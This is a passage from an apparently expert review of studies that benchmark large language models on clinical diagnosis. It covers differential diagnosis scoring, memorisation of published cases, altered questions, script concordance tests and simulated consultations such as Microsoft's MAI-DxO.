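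If a model judges each option correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all k options right with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.75, it would get at least one option wrong 82% of the time when there are six options and 44% of the time when there are two. Some of the gap between differential and final diagnosis may arise because a differential has more parts to get right.

All-or-nothing marking also magnifies differences between models. If better reasoning raised q, the chance of judging each option correctly, from 0.75 to 0.80, the share of perfect answers to a six-option question would rise from 18% to 26%. A 5-point gain on each option would therefore appear as an 8-point gain in perfect answers.

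Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of the DeepSeek large language model for clinical diagnostic reasoning*, used more lenient marking on 29 cases from the Merck Manual, the North American name for the MSD Manual. These are probably the same cases that Rao used. DeepSeek scored 73.0% on differential diagnosis and 97.7% on final diagnosis. A single rater marked each item separately and averaged the results, so a mostly correct list earned most of the marks. The 73.0% is close to the 75% that Rao's models scored with partial credit, which suggests that the two studies differ in what they count as success, not in how well the models did.

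The DeepSeek result is not evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because the paper identifies the model only as the version of 9 February 2025, which could have been V3 or R1. The team also typed in the correct findings wherever a question depended on an image, which made the task easier.

One of DeepSeek's rare errors on final diagnosis involved a two-year-old boy who had been coughing and short of breath for a day. DeepSeek correctly diagnosed an inhaled object but placed it in the right lung, where inhaled objects most often go because the right airway is wider and steeper. The boy was wheezing mainly on the left, so the answer fit the usual pattern but not the evidence in this case. Checking ought to catch this sort of mistake.

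Models have improved at both differential and final diagnosis. Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, tested an early ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 on 36 MSD vignettes and gave a point for each correct decision. It scored 60.3% on differential diagnosis and 76.9% on final diagnosis. The version of DeepSeek from two years later scored about 13 and 21 points higher, respectively, although its test set left out seven of the older vignettes.

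Rao and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The models' failure rate can't show this, because a model fails whether it lists too many conditions or too few. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how often they would match the answer key exactly. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest stage in all three studies, even with partial credit, but a failure rate above 80% makes the weakness look much worse than it is.

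### Case reports with and without test results

A differential is harder than a final diagnosis partly because the doctor has less information. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by giving models the same cases with different amounts of information. Its benchmark, MedR-Bench, contains 1,453 cases from published case reports, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment.

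In the easiest version of the diagnostic task, the model received every test result in the report. In the other two versions, it started with only the history and physical examination and had to request tests, either once or over up to five rounds. GPT-4o played the patient and supplied the results. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Model | One request for tests | Up to five rounds | All results given |
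|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.8 | 76.2 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.6 | 68.8 | 86.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.7 | 74.7 | 85.1 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| o3-mini | 65.0 | 67.2 | 83.9 |

The models scored about 18 to 21 points higher with all the results than after a single request. The best and worst models differed by only 8 points after one request and 6 points with all the results. All five are reasoning models, so the benchmark can't show whether a general model would have done worse.

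The models were poor at choosing tests. When limited to one request, they asked for only 38% to 44% of the tests in the case reports, and most of the tests they asked for were not in the reports. This measure is somewhat harsh, because a sensible test counts as wrong if the patient's own doctors did not order it or the report left it out. Extra rounds of requests hardly changed the share of reported tests they asked for, and the models often repeated requests that the simulated patient had already answered.

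R1 and QwQ-32B nevertheless diagnosed more patients correctly after several rounds, and QwQ-32B gained 11 points. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models benefited from the extra computation as they went over the results again. If so, a test with a single answer would miss this benefit of longer reasoning. But Baichuan-M1 lost more than five points, possibly because it is a small model that handles long conversations poorly.

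Treatment was much harder than diagnosis. Even when R1 had the correct diagnosis, its treatment plan was judged acceptable in only 30.5% of cases. Several treatments may suit the same disease, so the low figure partly reflects the difficulty of marking a plan against one published example.

### R1 against o1 and GPT-4

R1 and o1 performed about equally well on published cases in *Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks* (Tordjman, Liu and colleagues, 2025). On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, accuracy was 0.57 for R1 and 0.55 for o1 (P = 0.76). On a second collection, Médicilline, it was 0.74 for R1 and 0.76 for o1. The comparison is useful for choosing between the two, but since both are reasoning models, it doesn't show what reasoning training adds.

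The study did include a general model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. It scored 0.83 on questions from the United States medical licensing examination, while R1 scored 0.92 and o1 scored 0.95. These models come from three companies and differ in their training text, so the gap is no better evidence than the one between o1 and GPT-4.

Chan, Xu and Lv (2025) found a less favourable result for a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*. They tested R1 on 100 of the same journal's CPCs and compared its results with GPT-4's on 70 CPCs from an earlier study.

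| Measure | R1, 100 cases | GPT-4, 70 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 35% | 39% |
| Correct diagnosis in the list | 48% | 64% |
| Average length of the list | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Average quality score, out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

R1 listed the correct diagnosis significantly less often (P = 0.036), but its lists scored just as well for quality. The quality score includes credit for near misses, so R1 seems to have come close more often without naming the exact disease. Chan and colleagues suggest that R1's longer lists may explain its lower rate of correct diagnoses, but length alone can't explain it, because adding entries to a list can't lower the chance that it contains the answer.

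The GPT-4 results come from an earlier study with different cases and raters. Differences in case difficulty or marking strictness could have hidden an advantage for R1 or created an apparent one. Strictness varied even within the new study, where the two main raters agreed on only 72% of scores (κ = 0.565).

The samples are also too small to justify the word "comparable". An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct final diagnoses runs from 18 points in GPT-4's favour to 11 points in R1's.

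Comparing scores across studies can mislead. R1's 48% is 30 points below the 78.3% that Brodeur and colleagues reported for o1-preview on CPCs from an overlapping period, yet R1 matched o1 when Tordjman's team tested them together. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the cases, prompts and marking. The marking rule alone can move a score by about 20 points. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, o1-preview's 78.3% rises to 97.9% if near misses count.

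Published comparisons of DeepSeek with other language models are inconclusive. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review of published studies, counted 283 such comparisons. DeepSeek did better in 44.5% of them and worse in 25.8%, and the rest had no clear winner. The reviewers rated only 6.8% of the evidence as high quality.

### MedHELM's clinical decision tasks

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) compared nine models on 37 benchmarks, 12 of them in a category called clinical decision support. The researchers ranked the models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons each won. R1 and o3-mini tied for first with 66%, but two versions of Claude Sonnet, both run as general models, followed with 63%, and GPT-4o had 58%.

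A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so it can make small leads look large. R1's win rate was 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, but their average scores across all the benchmarks were 0.75 and 0.74.

In clinical decision support, the reasoning models o3-mini and R1 averaged 0.77 and 0.70, while GPT-4o averaged 0.71. A single benchmark, EHRSHOT, lowered R1's average. It tests whether models can predict what will happen to patients from their records, and R1 scored 0.22 on it, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 0.91. Without EHRSHOT, the averages would be about 0.78 for o3-mini, 0.74 for R1 and 0.72 for GPT-4o.

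Little of this category tests diagnosis in the usual sense. Four of its 12 benchmarks are sets of examination questions, and others test medical calculations or finding errors in notes. o3-mini's lead supports the idea that reasoning models are better at a mixture of clinical tasks, but it is weak evidence that they are better at diagnosing patients.

### Cases that models may have memorised

A model tested on published cases may recall the diagnosis from its training text instead of working it out, a risk that is mostly absent with hospital records. The risk is particularly high for the MSD vignettes, because 34 of the 36 that Rao's team used to test ChatGPT in 2023 were already online by September 2021.

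However, memorisation can't have been complete, because a model that had memorised the MSD answer keys would not have failed more than 80% of the differential questions. Models might still have memorised the final diagnoses, since a short name is easier to memorise than a combination of ticked options. That would widen the gap between the two stages.

Chan and colleagues were too confident in ruling out memorisation of their CPCs on the grounds that R1's training data reportedly ended in July 2024 and excluded subscription journals. Most of their cases appeared before that date, and other websites and papers may describe a case even if the journal is behind a paywall.

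Qiu and colleagues used only case reports published after July 2024, but three of their five models had no disclosed training cutoff. MedHELM's researchers kept 14 of their datasets private. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) instead uses MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate so that models face new questions. However, new questions don't come with a real patient whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed.

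Memorisation can create or hide an advantage for reasoning models. These models tend to be newer, so their training text is more likely to include a given case, which would inflate their lead in a ranking such as Rao's. In a matched pair such as V3 and R1, memorised cases raise both scores and leave less room for reasoning to help. Long reasoning might also give R1 more chances to recall a case from its training text, which would look like better diagnosis.

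### Hints left in edited cases

The person writing up a case usually already knows the diagnosis, so the choice of details hints at it. A report on the retired teacher would include the pulled tooth and the new murmur, but would probably leave out her old knee injury and a slightly abnormal liver test that proved irrelevant.

CPCs keep more of the original uncertainty than most case reports. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes their order as a case presentation, an expert's differential, and then the later tests and final diagnosis. Researchers can end the text just before the expert's differential, as Chan and colleagues did. This removes the discussion of the answer, but someone has still chosen which findings to present.

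For MedR-Bench, GPT-4o further edited each report by reorganising it into a standard format. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced errors. It may also have left strong clues in the test results, such as a biopsy or genetic finding that is nearly enough to establish the diagnosis.

When given all the test results, all five models were one to four points more accurate on rare diseases than on the full set of cases. When they had to request all their tests at once, three of the five were less accurate on rare diseases. Qiu and colleagues interpret the similar scores as a sign of robust medical knowledge. But rare diseases are normally harder to diagnose, and a decisive test result in the case report would explain why the models did no worse on them when they had all the results.

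Hints of this kind probably hide an advantage for reasoning models more often than they create one. If reasoning helps most when findings conflict, it adds little in a case that omits the conflicting findings, because a general model can recognise the remaining pattern straight away.

### Marking by another model

Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o mark five models' answers to 957 diagnostic cases, since doctors could not easily have marked them all. In a manual check of 100 diagnoses, GPT-4o's verdict was correct 96% of the time. At that rate it would misjudge about 38 cases for each model. With all the results available, R1 led Gemini by only 28 cases. Mistakes that affect both models equally would mostly cancel out, so R1 may well be better, but a slight preference by GPT-4o for one model's style could produce a gap of that size. GPT-4o's verdicts on treatment plans were correct only 84% of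 the time, and the models' scores differed too little for their order to mean much.

MedHELM used a jury of three language models to rate open-ended answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another, though agreement was modest in both cases (intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). The check covered only 56 answers, all clinical notes or replies to patients' questions, so it did not test how well the jury judges a diagnosis. *Automating expert level medical reasoning evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation with experts of up to 0.87 for its own method, which compares a model's reasoning with detailed rationales, but that figure also concerns the quality of explanations rather than of diagnoses.

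Grading that rewards completeness may favour reasoning models simply because they write more. MedR-Bench shows the effect of length within one model, R1. It used GPT-4o to check how many of the reasoning steps in the case reports appeared in R1's output when R1 had all the test results. GPT-4o found 78% of them in the explanation R1 gave with its answer and 91% in the longer reasoning trace. About 10% of the steps in the trace added nothing to the diagnosis, compared with 3% in the explanation.

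## Tests that alter the question or add uncertain findings

Some researchers test whether a model depends on memorised cases by changing a familiar question so that the remembered answer no longer fits. Others add a new finding and check whether the model's estimate moves by a sensible amount. If reasoning models lose less accuracy than general models when a question changes, they probably depend less on its familiar form. But a change may also make the question harder, even for a doctor who reasons well.

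### Removing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer in 68 of them. Six models, all prompted to reason step by step, then answered both versions.

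*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of the questions, in which a newborn has a foot that turns inward, a condition that usually corrects itself. The original answer is "Reassurance". In the altered version, the model has to reject every treatment offered.

| Model | Type | Original, correct of 68 | Altered, correct of 68 | Drop in points |
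|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | general | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | general | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | general | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The reasoning models lost 12.5 points on average, and the general models lost 34. Every model had the same prompt to reason, so writing out the steps does not fully explain the gap. Reasoning training may explain it, but the study included no matched pair, such as R1 and V3, to test this.

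The paper contains some slips. Its text and table assign different numbers to three of the general models, and the table above follows the text, which agrees with Dolan's figures. The published confidence intervals also seem to be based on 74 questions, since all their endpoints are multiples of 1/74. Bedi and colleagues call even R1's drop statistically significant, but in an exact McNemar test it would be significant only if R1 lost six correct answers and gained none. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reported that DeepSeek got six questions wrong, but six was the drop in its correct answers, and it got 11 altered questions wrong.

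The two versions don't require quite the same reasoning, although Bedi and colleagues argue that they do and that a model that truly reasons should therefore do equally well on both. The original question only requires the model to rank the options, whereas the altered one requires it to decide that the best remaining option is not good enough. Suppose a question asks for the next test for the retired teacher with suspected endocarditis, and "None of the other answers" has replaced the correct option, blood cultures. An ultrasound scan of the heart is still a sensible test, and a doctor might well choose it. The clinician confirmed only 68 of the 100 altered questions, perhaps because many of the others still had a defensible option.

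The test therefore also measures how willing a model is to reject all the other choices. A model that always picked "None of the other answers" would score 100% on the altered questions without any medical knowledge. One control would be to put the same option in place of a wrong answer. A model that reasons well should then ignore it, and a model that is merely reluctant to choose it would lose nothing. The study had neither this control nor doctors taking the altered test, so its results show that general models depended heavily on seeing the expected answer, but not how much of the drop was a failure of medical reasoning. Bedi told Dolan that other ways of testing reasoning might reveal different strengths or weaknesses.

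### Familiar cues that point the wrong way

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced 100 questions, each designed to suggest a familiar but wrong answer. The questions were meant to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which past experience with a type of problem blocks a better solution. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but was born without a brain. In another, a test result is just past the usual treatment threshold, but the context makes the threshold irrelevant. About half the questions include an option to seek more information.

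R1 scored 52%, V3 50%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50% and o1 48%. Five doctors averaged 66%. The reasoning models lacked the advantage they had in Bedi's test, and R1 and V3 are a much better matched pair than any in that study. The prompt again told every model to reason step by step, so V3 wrote out some reasoning too. With only 100 questions, a true gap of several points in either direction is possible.

Some of the errors were bizarre. When a question involved measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. R1 made the same mistake, and its reasoning trace contained the same false claim.

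The questions were also hard for people. On 20 of the 100, most of the doctors answered incorrectly, although three physicians had reviewed each question for suitability. Over repeated attempts at those 20, R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence against widespread errors in the answer key, since ambiguous questions should have produced inconsistent answers. But a model can also be marked wrong every time because the key is wrong.

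Kim and colleagues' test can expose a weakness in a model, but a poor score does not mean that the model would misdiagnose half of its patients. They chose situations that almost never arise, and the familiar answer is usually correct in ordinary practice. To estimate how often the weakness would harm patients, researchers would need to know how often such misleading cases occur in a clinic.

### Pairs of similar patients

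*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 217 pairs of cases in the *MamaReason* experiment, uses more realistic alterations. Specialists in obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics wrote each case as a patient or parent might tell it. They then made as few changes as they could to shift the correct diagnosis, such as replacing a symptom, changing its timing or adding a risk factor. Some pairs still differ in several findings.

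Adewuyi and colleagues report robust accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model diagnoses both cases correctly, and the bias trap rate, which they took from an earlier benchmark, *MedEinst* (2026):

bias trap rate = PF / (PP + PF)

PP is the number of pairs in which a model got both cases right, and PF is the number in which it got only the original right. Of the pairs where the model got the original right, the rate is the share where it got the altered case wrong. The table gives percentages for the models that worked without an outside source of medical text.

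| Model | Original correct | Both correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 60.8 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4 | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5 | 54.8 | 27.2 | 50.4 |

These models are much newer than those in Bedi's study, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the original cases, but GPT-5.4 got both cases in a pair right 12 percentage points more often. The paper does not report reasoning settings, so the ranking cannot show what reasoning contributed.

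Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the failures on altered cases to diagnostic fixation, in which a model sticks to the original diagnosis after the decisive findings have changed. However, the bias trap rate counts any wrong answer to the altered case, not just a repeat of the original diagnosis. Their counts for GPT-4o, which received medical text from their own retrieval system, suggest that ordinary error explains the rate. GPT-4o diagnosed 167 originals correctly and failed 60 of the matching altered cases, or 35.9%. It misdiagnosed the other 50 originals and failed 18 of the matching altered cases, or 36%. It was therefore about as likely to fail an altered case whether or not it had diagnosed the original correctly, although differences in difficulty between pairs could hide a modest amount of fixation.

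GPT-4o was still 13 points less accurate on the altered cases than on the originals. This may be because the altered cases describe less typical patients or have harder diagnoses. A fairer measure of fixation would count how often a model gives the original diagnosis for an altered case.

In an analysis of 113 failures, Adewuyi and colleagues classed 49% as missing critical information, 32% as too little thinking and 9% as overthinking. These figures suggest that more reasoning should help. It did in the *MamaReason* experiment, but a token limit initially hid the benefit. The version of the model with reinforcement learning got both cases right in 53.5% of pairs when it answered directly, but in only 45.2% when it had 3,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer. It often ran out of tokens before answering in the required format. When the researchers' program prompted it to finish, the score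 rose to 63.6%. *MamaReason* reports that in 67 of the 94 unfinished cases, the model's reasoning already contained the diagnosis it gave when prompted.

### Changing the language of the prompt

Translating a case changes its wording but not its clinical details. For *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 vignettes in French and translated them into English. Two physicians marked each answer out of 18, with up to 3 marks for the diagnosis and 15 for the written reasoning. The first column of figures below shows the average advantage of English over French, and the others show the percentage of ratings that gave the diagnosis full marks.

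| Model | English minus French, out of 18 | Diagnosis, English | Diagnosis, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.08 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.49 | 77.8 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.91 | 68.1 | 63.3 |

The overall difference was significant for every model in the table except o3. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, also did significantly better in English, by 0.78. The two reasoning models had the smallest gaps, but R1's was close to GPT-4-Turbo's, and both reasoning models were newer than the general models. o3 had little room to show a gap because its median score was a perfect 18 in both languages. The two physicians barely agreed on which of o3's answers were better (intraclass correlations of 0.22 in English and 0.15 in French).

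Language affected the written reasoning more than the diagnosis. For the diagnosis alone, only Llama showed a significant difference between languages. A French-speaking doctor using R1 might therefore get a less complete explanation but usually the same diagnosis. The results may not apply to languages with much less medical text for training models.

*MediQAl* compares R1 with V3 on a set of French medical questions. On open questions, V3 scored 13 points lower when a question needed several steps of reasoning than when it tested understanding. The gap was smaller for R1, at 9.5 points. It was also smaller for o3 (8.3 points) than for GPT-4o (13.7). Across all the models tested, however, the gap was nearly the same for reasoning models (7.3 points) as for general ones (7.8).

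### How script concordance tests work

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess judgement under uncertainty. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, adds one finding, and asks how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. The answers run from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Some questions ask about a test or treatment instead. Each answer's score depends on how many members of an expert panel chose it, so several answers can earn credit.

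Suppose the doctor suspects endocarditis in the retired teacher, and her first blood cultures have grown nothing after two days. This counts against endocarditis but doesn't rule it out, because some cases never produce a positive culture. Under the usual scoring method, an answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. With an invented panel of 15 experts, the credit might be:

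| Answer | Experts choosing it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| −1 | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

A model that answers −2 has revised its judgement in the right direction but scores lower than one that ignores the finding. A low score can therefore result from revising too far as well as from misunderstanding the evidence.

Even specialists score well below 100%, because they don't always choose the most popular answer. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reported average scores of 77 for specialists, 71 for residents and 52 for students on a test for cancer doctors. But scores don't always rise with experience. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students’ clinical reasoning* (Duggan and Charlin, 2012) reported that fifth-year students averaged 69 on a test that counted towards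 their assessment, while sixth-year volunteers averaged 64.

### Reasoning models on script concordance questions

Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten collections, on which 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians had been scored. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested four models and found that GPT-4o scored 63.6% and o1-preview 58.5%. The final paper, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, tested ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 came first with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, while o1-preview scored 58.2%, R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%.

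The best model was a reasoning model, but three other reasoning models scored well below GPT-4o. This is among the clearest evidence that gains in mathematics need not carry over to diagnosis. The models matched or beat students on several of the ten collections but did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings. The scoring favours doctors, because the answer key consists of other doctors' opinions, including any mistakes they share.

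The reasoning models gave too many extreme answers (−2 and +2) and too few answers of 0, a pattern that Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) describe in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They suggest that training models to produce long chains of thought may encourage them to commit to a conclusion early. Training with verifiable rewards could plausibly have that effect, because the model gets no reward for saying that a finding changes little. But the models might also just have a habit of choosing the ends of the scale. McCoy's results cannot show which explanation is right without a comparison to a version of the same model that lacks reasoning training.

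*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, and its current version includes newer models. Emergency doctors wrote 194 cases from real hospital notes, with 787 points at which a new finding might change the likelihood of a diagnosis. Two doctors rated each change on the same scale, and a third settled disagreements. The team scored the models with a weighted kappa, which penalises slightly too extreme answers less than the usual scoring can.

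| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors on each change (κ) | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.662 | 0.652 |
| Agreement on ranking the diagnoses (ρ) | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.591 |
| Correct final diagnosis ranked first | 69.6% | 70.1% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Answers other than 0 | 354 | 323 | 418 | 737 |

Thinking did not help either model revise its estimates. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.2 and significantly worsened Claude's rankings. With thinking on, Claude changed its estimates far more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often, which counts against the idea that reasoning always makes a model commit more strongly. Mehandru and colleagues did not vary the amount of thinking, so more of it might have helped.

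All the models did much better when the prompt included a doctor's explanation of what each new finding meant. GPT-5.2's kappa rose to about 0.80 with thinking on or off. Mehandru and colleagues conclude that the models may lack skill in weighing evidence rather than medical knowledge, but the explanations often nearly give the answer. The doctors' judgement is also an imperfect standard, as the two who rated the cases gave exactly the same score only 53% of the time.

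### Confidence and the effect of earlier estimates

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Good calibration would help doctors decide when to check a model's answer. o1-preview's estimates for urinary infection were poorly calibrated.

Kim and colleagues estimated confidence from consistency. They put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated frequent agreement among the answers as high confidence. They then calculated the Brier score:

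Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the confidence in an answer, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is always completely confident but right only half the time scores 0.5, while one with 50% confidence in the same answers scores 0.25. R1, V3, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all overconfident on the misleading questions, so neither kind of training had eliminated overconfidence. Smaller models were generally worse.

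A model's earlier estimate can also make its later ones less accurate. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used records from 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate each patient's risk of needing one at several points in the stay. When the prompt included the model's previous estimate, the new one became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Seven other models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, also became less accurate on average.

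To isolate the cause, Zeng and Zhang changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26 points. That is too much if the current record already holds everything relevant, because the earlier estimate should then have no effect. But if the earlier estimate sums up evidence missing from the record, it should affect the new one, perhaps by more than 26 points.

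In a further experiment, they kept the earlier estimate fixed and changed the measurements of the patient's breathing. Strong evidence of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26. An estimate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall, which explains part of the difference, but a difference remained after they allowed for this. Even without its previous estimates, Qwen3-8B predicted which patients would need a ventilator barely better than chance (AUROC 0.545, against 0.5 for chance), so these results may not apply to models that are good at the task. Prompts that told Qwen3-8B to consider the current evidence first, or to avoid anchoring on its previous estimate, did not make its updates reliable.

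## Simulated consultations in which the model must ask for information

A script concordance test gives the model a new finding that someone has already chosen, whereas a doctor has to obtain such findings. The retired teacher's doctor learned about her tooth only because he asked about recent treatment. A vignette that mentions the tooth removes the need to ask. It also removes the need to choose tests, because the blood culture results are already in the text, and to decide when to stop gathering information, because the text ends.

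A doctor who stops examining a patient too soon can miss findings such as a heart murmur, but ordering every test wastes money, puts the patient at risk and may still lead the doctor to pursue the wrong disease. Models in MedR-Bench were much less accurate when they could request tests only once than when they had all the results, so obtaining the findings is a large part of the difficulty of diagnosis.

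### How a simulator holds back findings

In a simulated consultation, the model under test plays the doctor, and another language model has the full case file and plays the patient and the laboratory. The doctor model first receives a sentence or two about the patient. On each turn it asks a question, orders a test or gives a final diagnosis, which ends the consultation.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, converted 304 CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into consultations of this kind. The team, from Microsoft, was also testing its own diagnostic system. The simulator, called the Gatekeeper, runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It answers specific questions and returns the results of named tests, but does not interpret them and refuses vague requests.

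The simulator must also answer requests for findings that the published case does not mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but the doctor model could infer from this which lines of inquiry were unproductive. The team therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies, some with real findings and some with invented ones, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

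Unlike Microsoft's simulator, the one in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the case record word for word and replies that a test "was not performed yet" if the record lacks it. This avoids invented findings but brings back the hint that Microsoft's team had removed. The doctor model also requests the history by section, so it never has to ask specifically about dental work.

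### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO prompts a single language model to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between the three. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests when cheaper ones would do, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then agrees to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. The system works entirely through prompts, so it can run on any capable model.

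OpenAI's o3 marked each final diagnosis on a five-point scale, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. Microsoft's own physicians also marked 112 of the answers and disagreed with o3 on five of them. Each case cost $300 per visit plus the price of every test, based on one American health system's 2023 price list.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct, % | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
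| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

### What o3 did alone and what the system added

o3 accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. Putting it in the panel added 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, although combining several panels produced a significant gain of 6.9 points. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across all the models was 11 points.

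The 29-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large, but the two are not a matched pair. o3 spent almost three times as much, so some of its lead could come from having more test results. Spending cannot explain the whole gap, because o3 with a budget spent less than GPT-4o and was still 30 points more accurate. In that comparison, though, only o3 had the panel's help.

The panel helped o3 mainly by reducing the average cost, by 40% without a budget and by 69% with one. Some of this saving may come simply from mentioning cost, since the prompt for the models working alone did not mention it and told them to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. A fairer comparison would have been between the panel and o3 working alone with instructions to limit costs and look for evidence against its leading diagnosis.

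In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered toxins available in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795. Nori and colleagues read several cases in which the two disagreed and found that o3 alone seemed to anchor on its first impression, while the panel often looked for evidence against its own.

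### The conditions the physicians worked under

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the same Gatekeeper about the 56 newest cases by text chat. They could not use search engines, language models or other outside help, partly because the original cases are online. They had no time limit, but the team asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each.

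In practice these doctors would look things up and refer such patients to specialists, so their score of 19.9% is a poor measure of the care a patient would receive. The best physician scored 41%, still below GPT-4o. On average, GPT-4o led the physicians by 29 points and o3 alone led them by 59, so a general model without o3's reasoning training achieved about half of o3's lead.

Microsoft published a later version of the work in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time, some doctors could use textbooks and web searches. According to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard journal cases, while doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with them. Access to references thus reduced the system's advantage from almost four times the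 doctors' accuracy to 2.3 times. The study again included no specialists.

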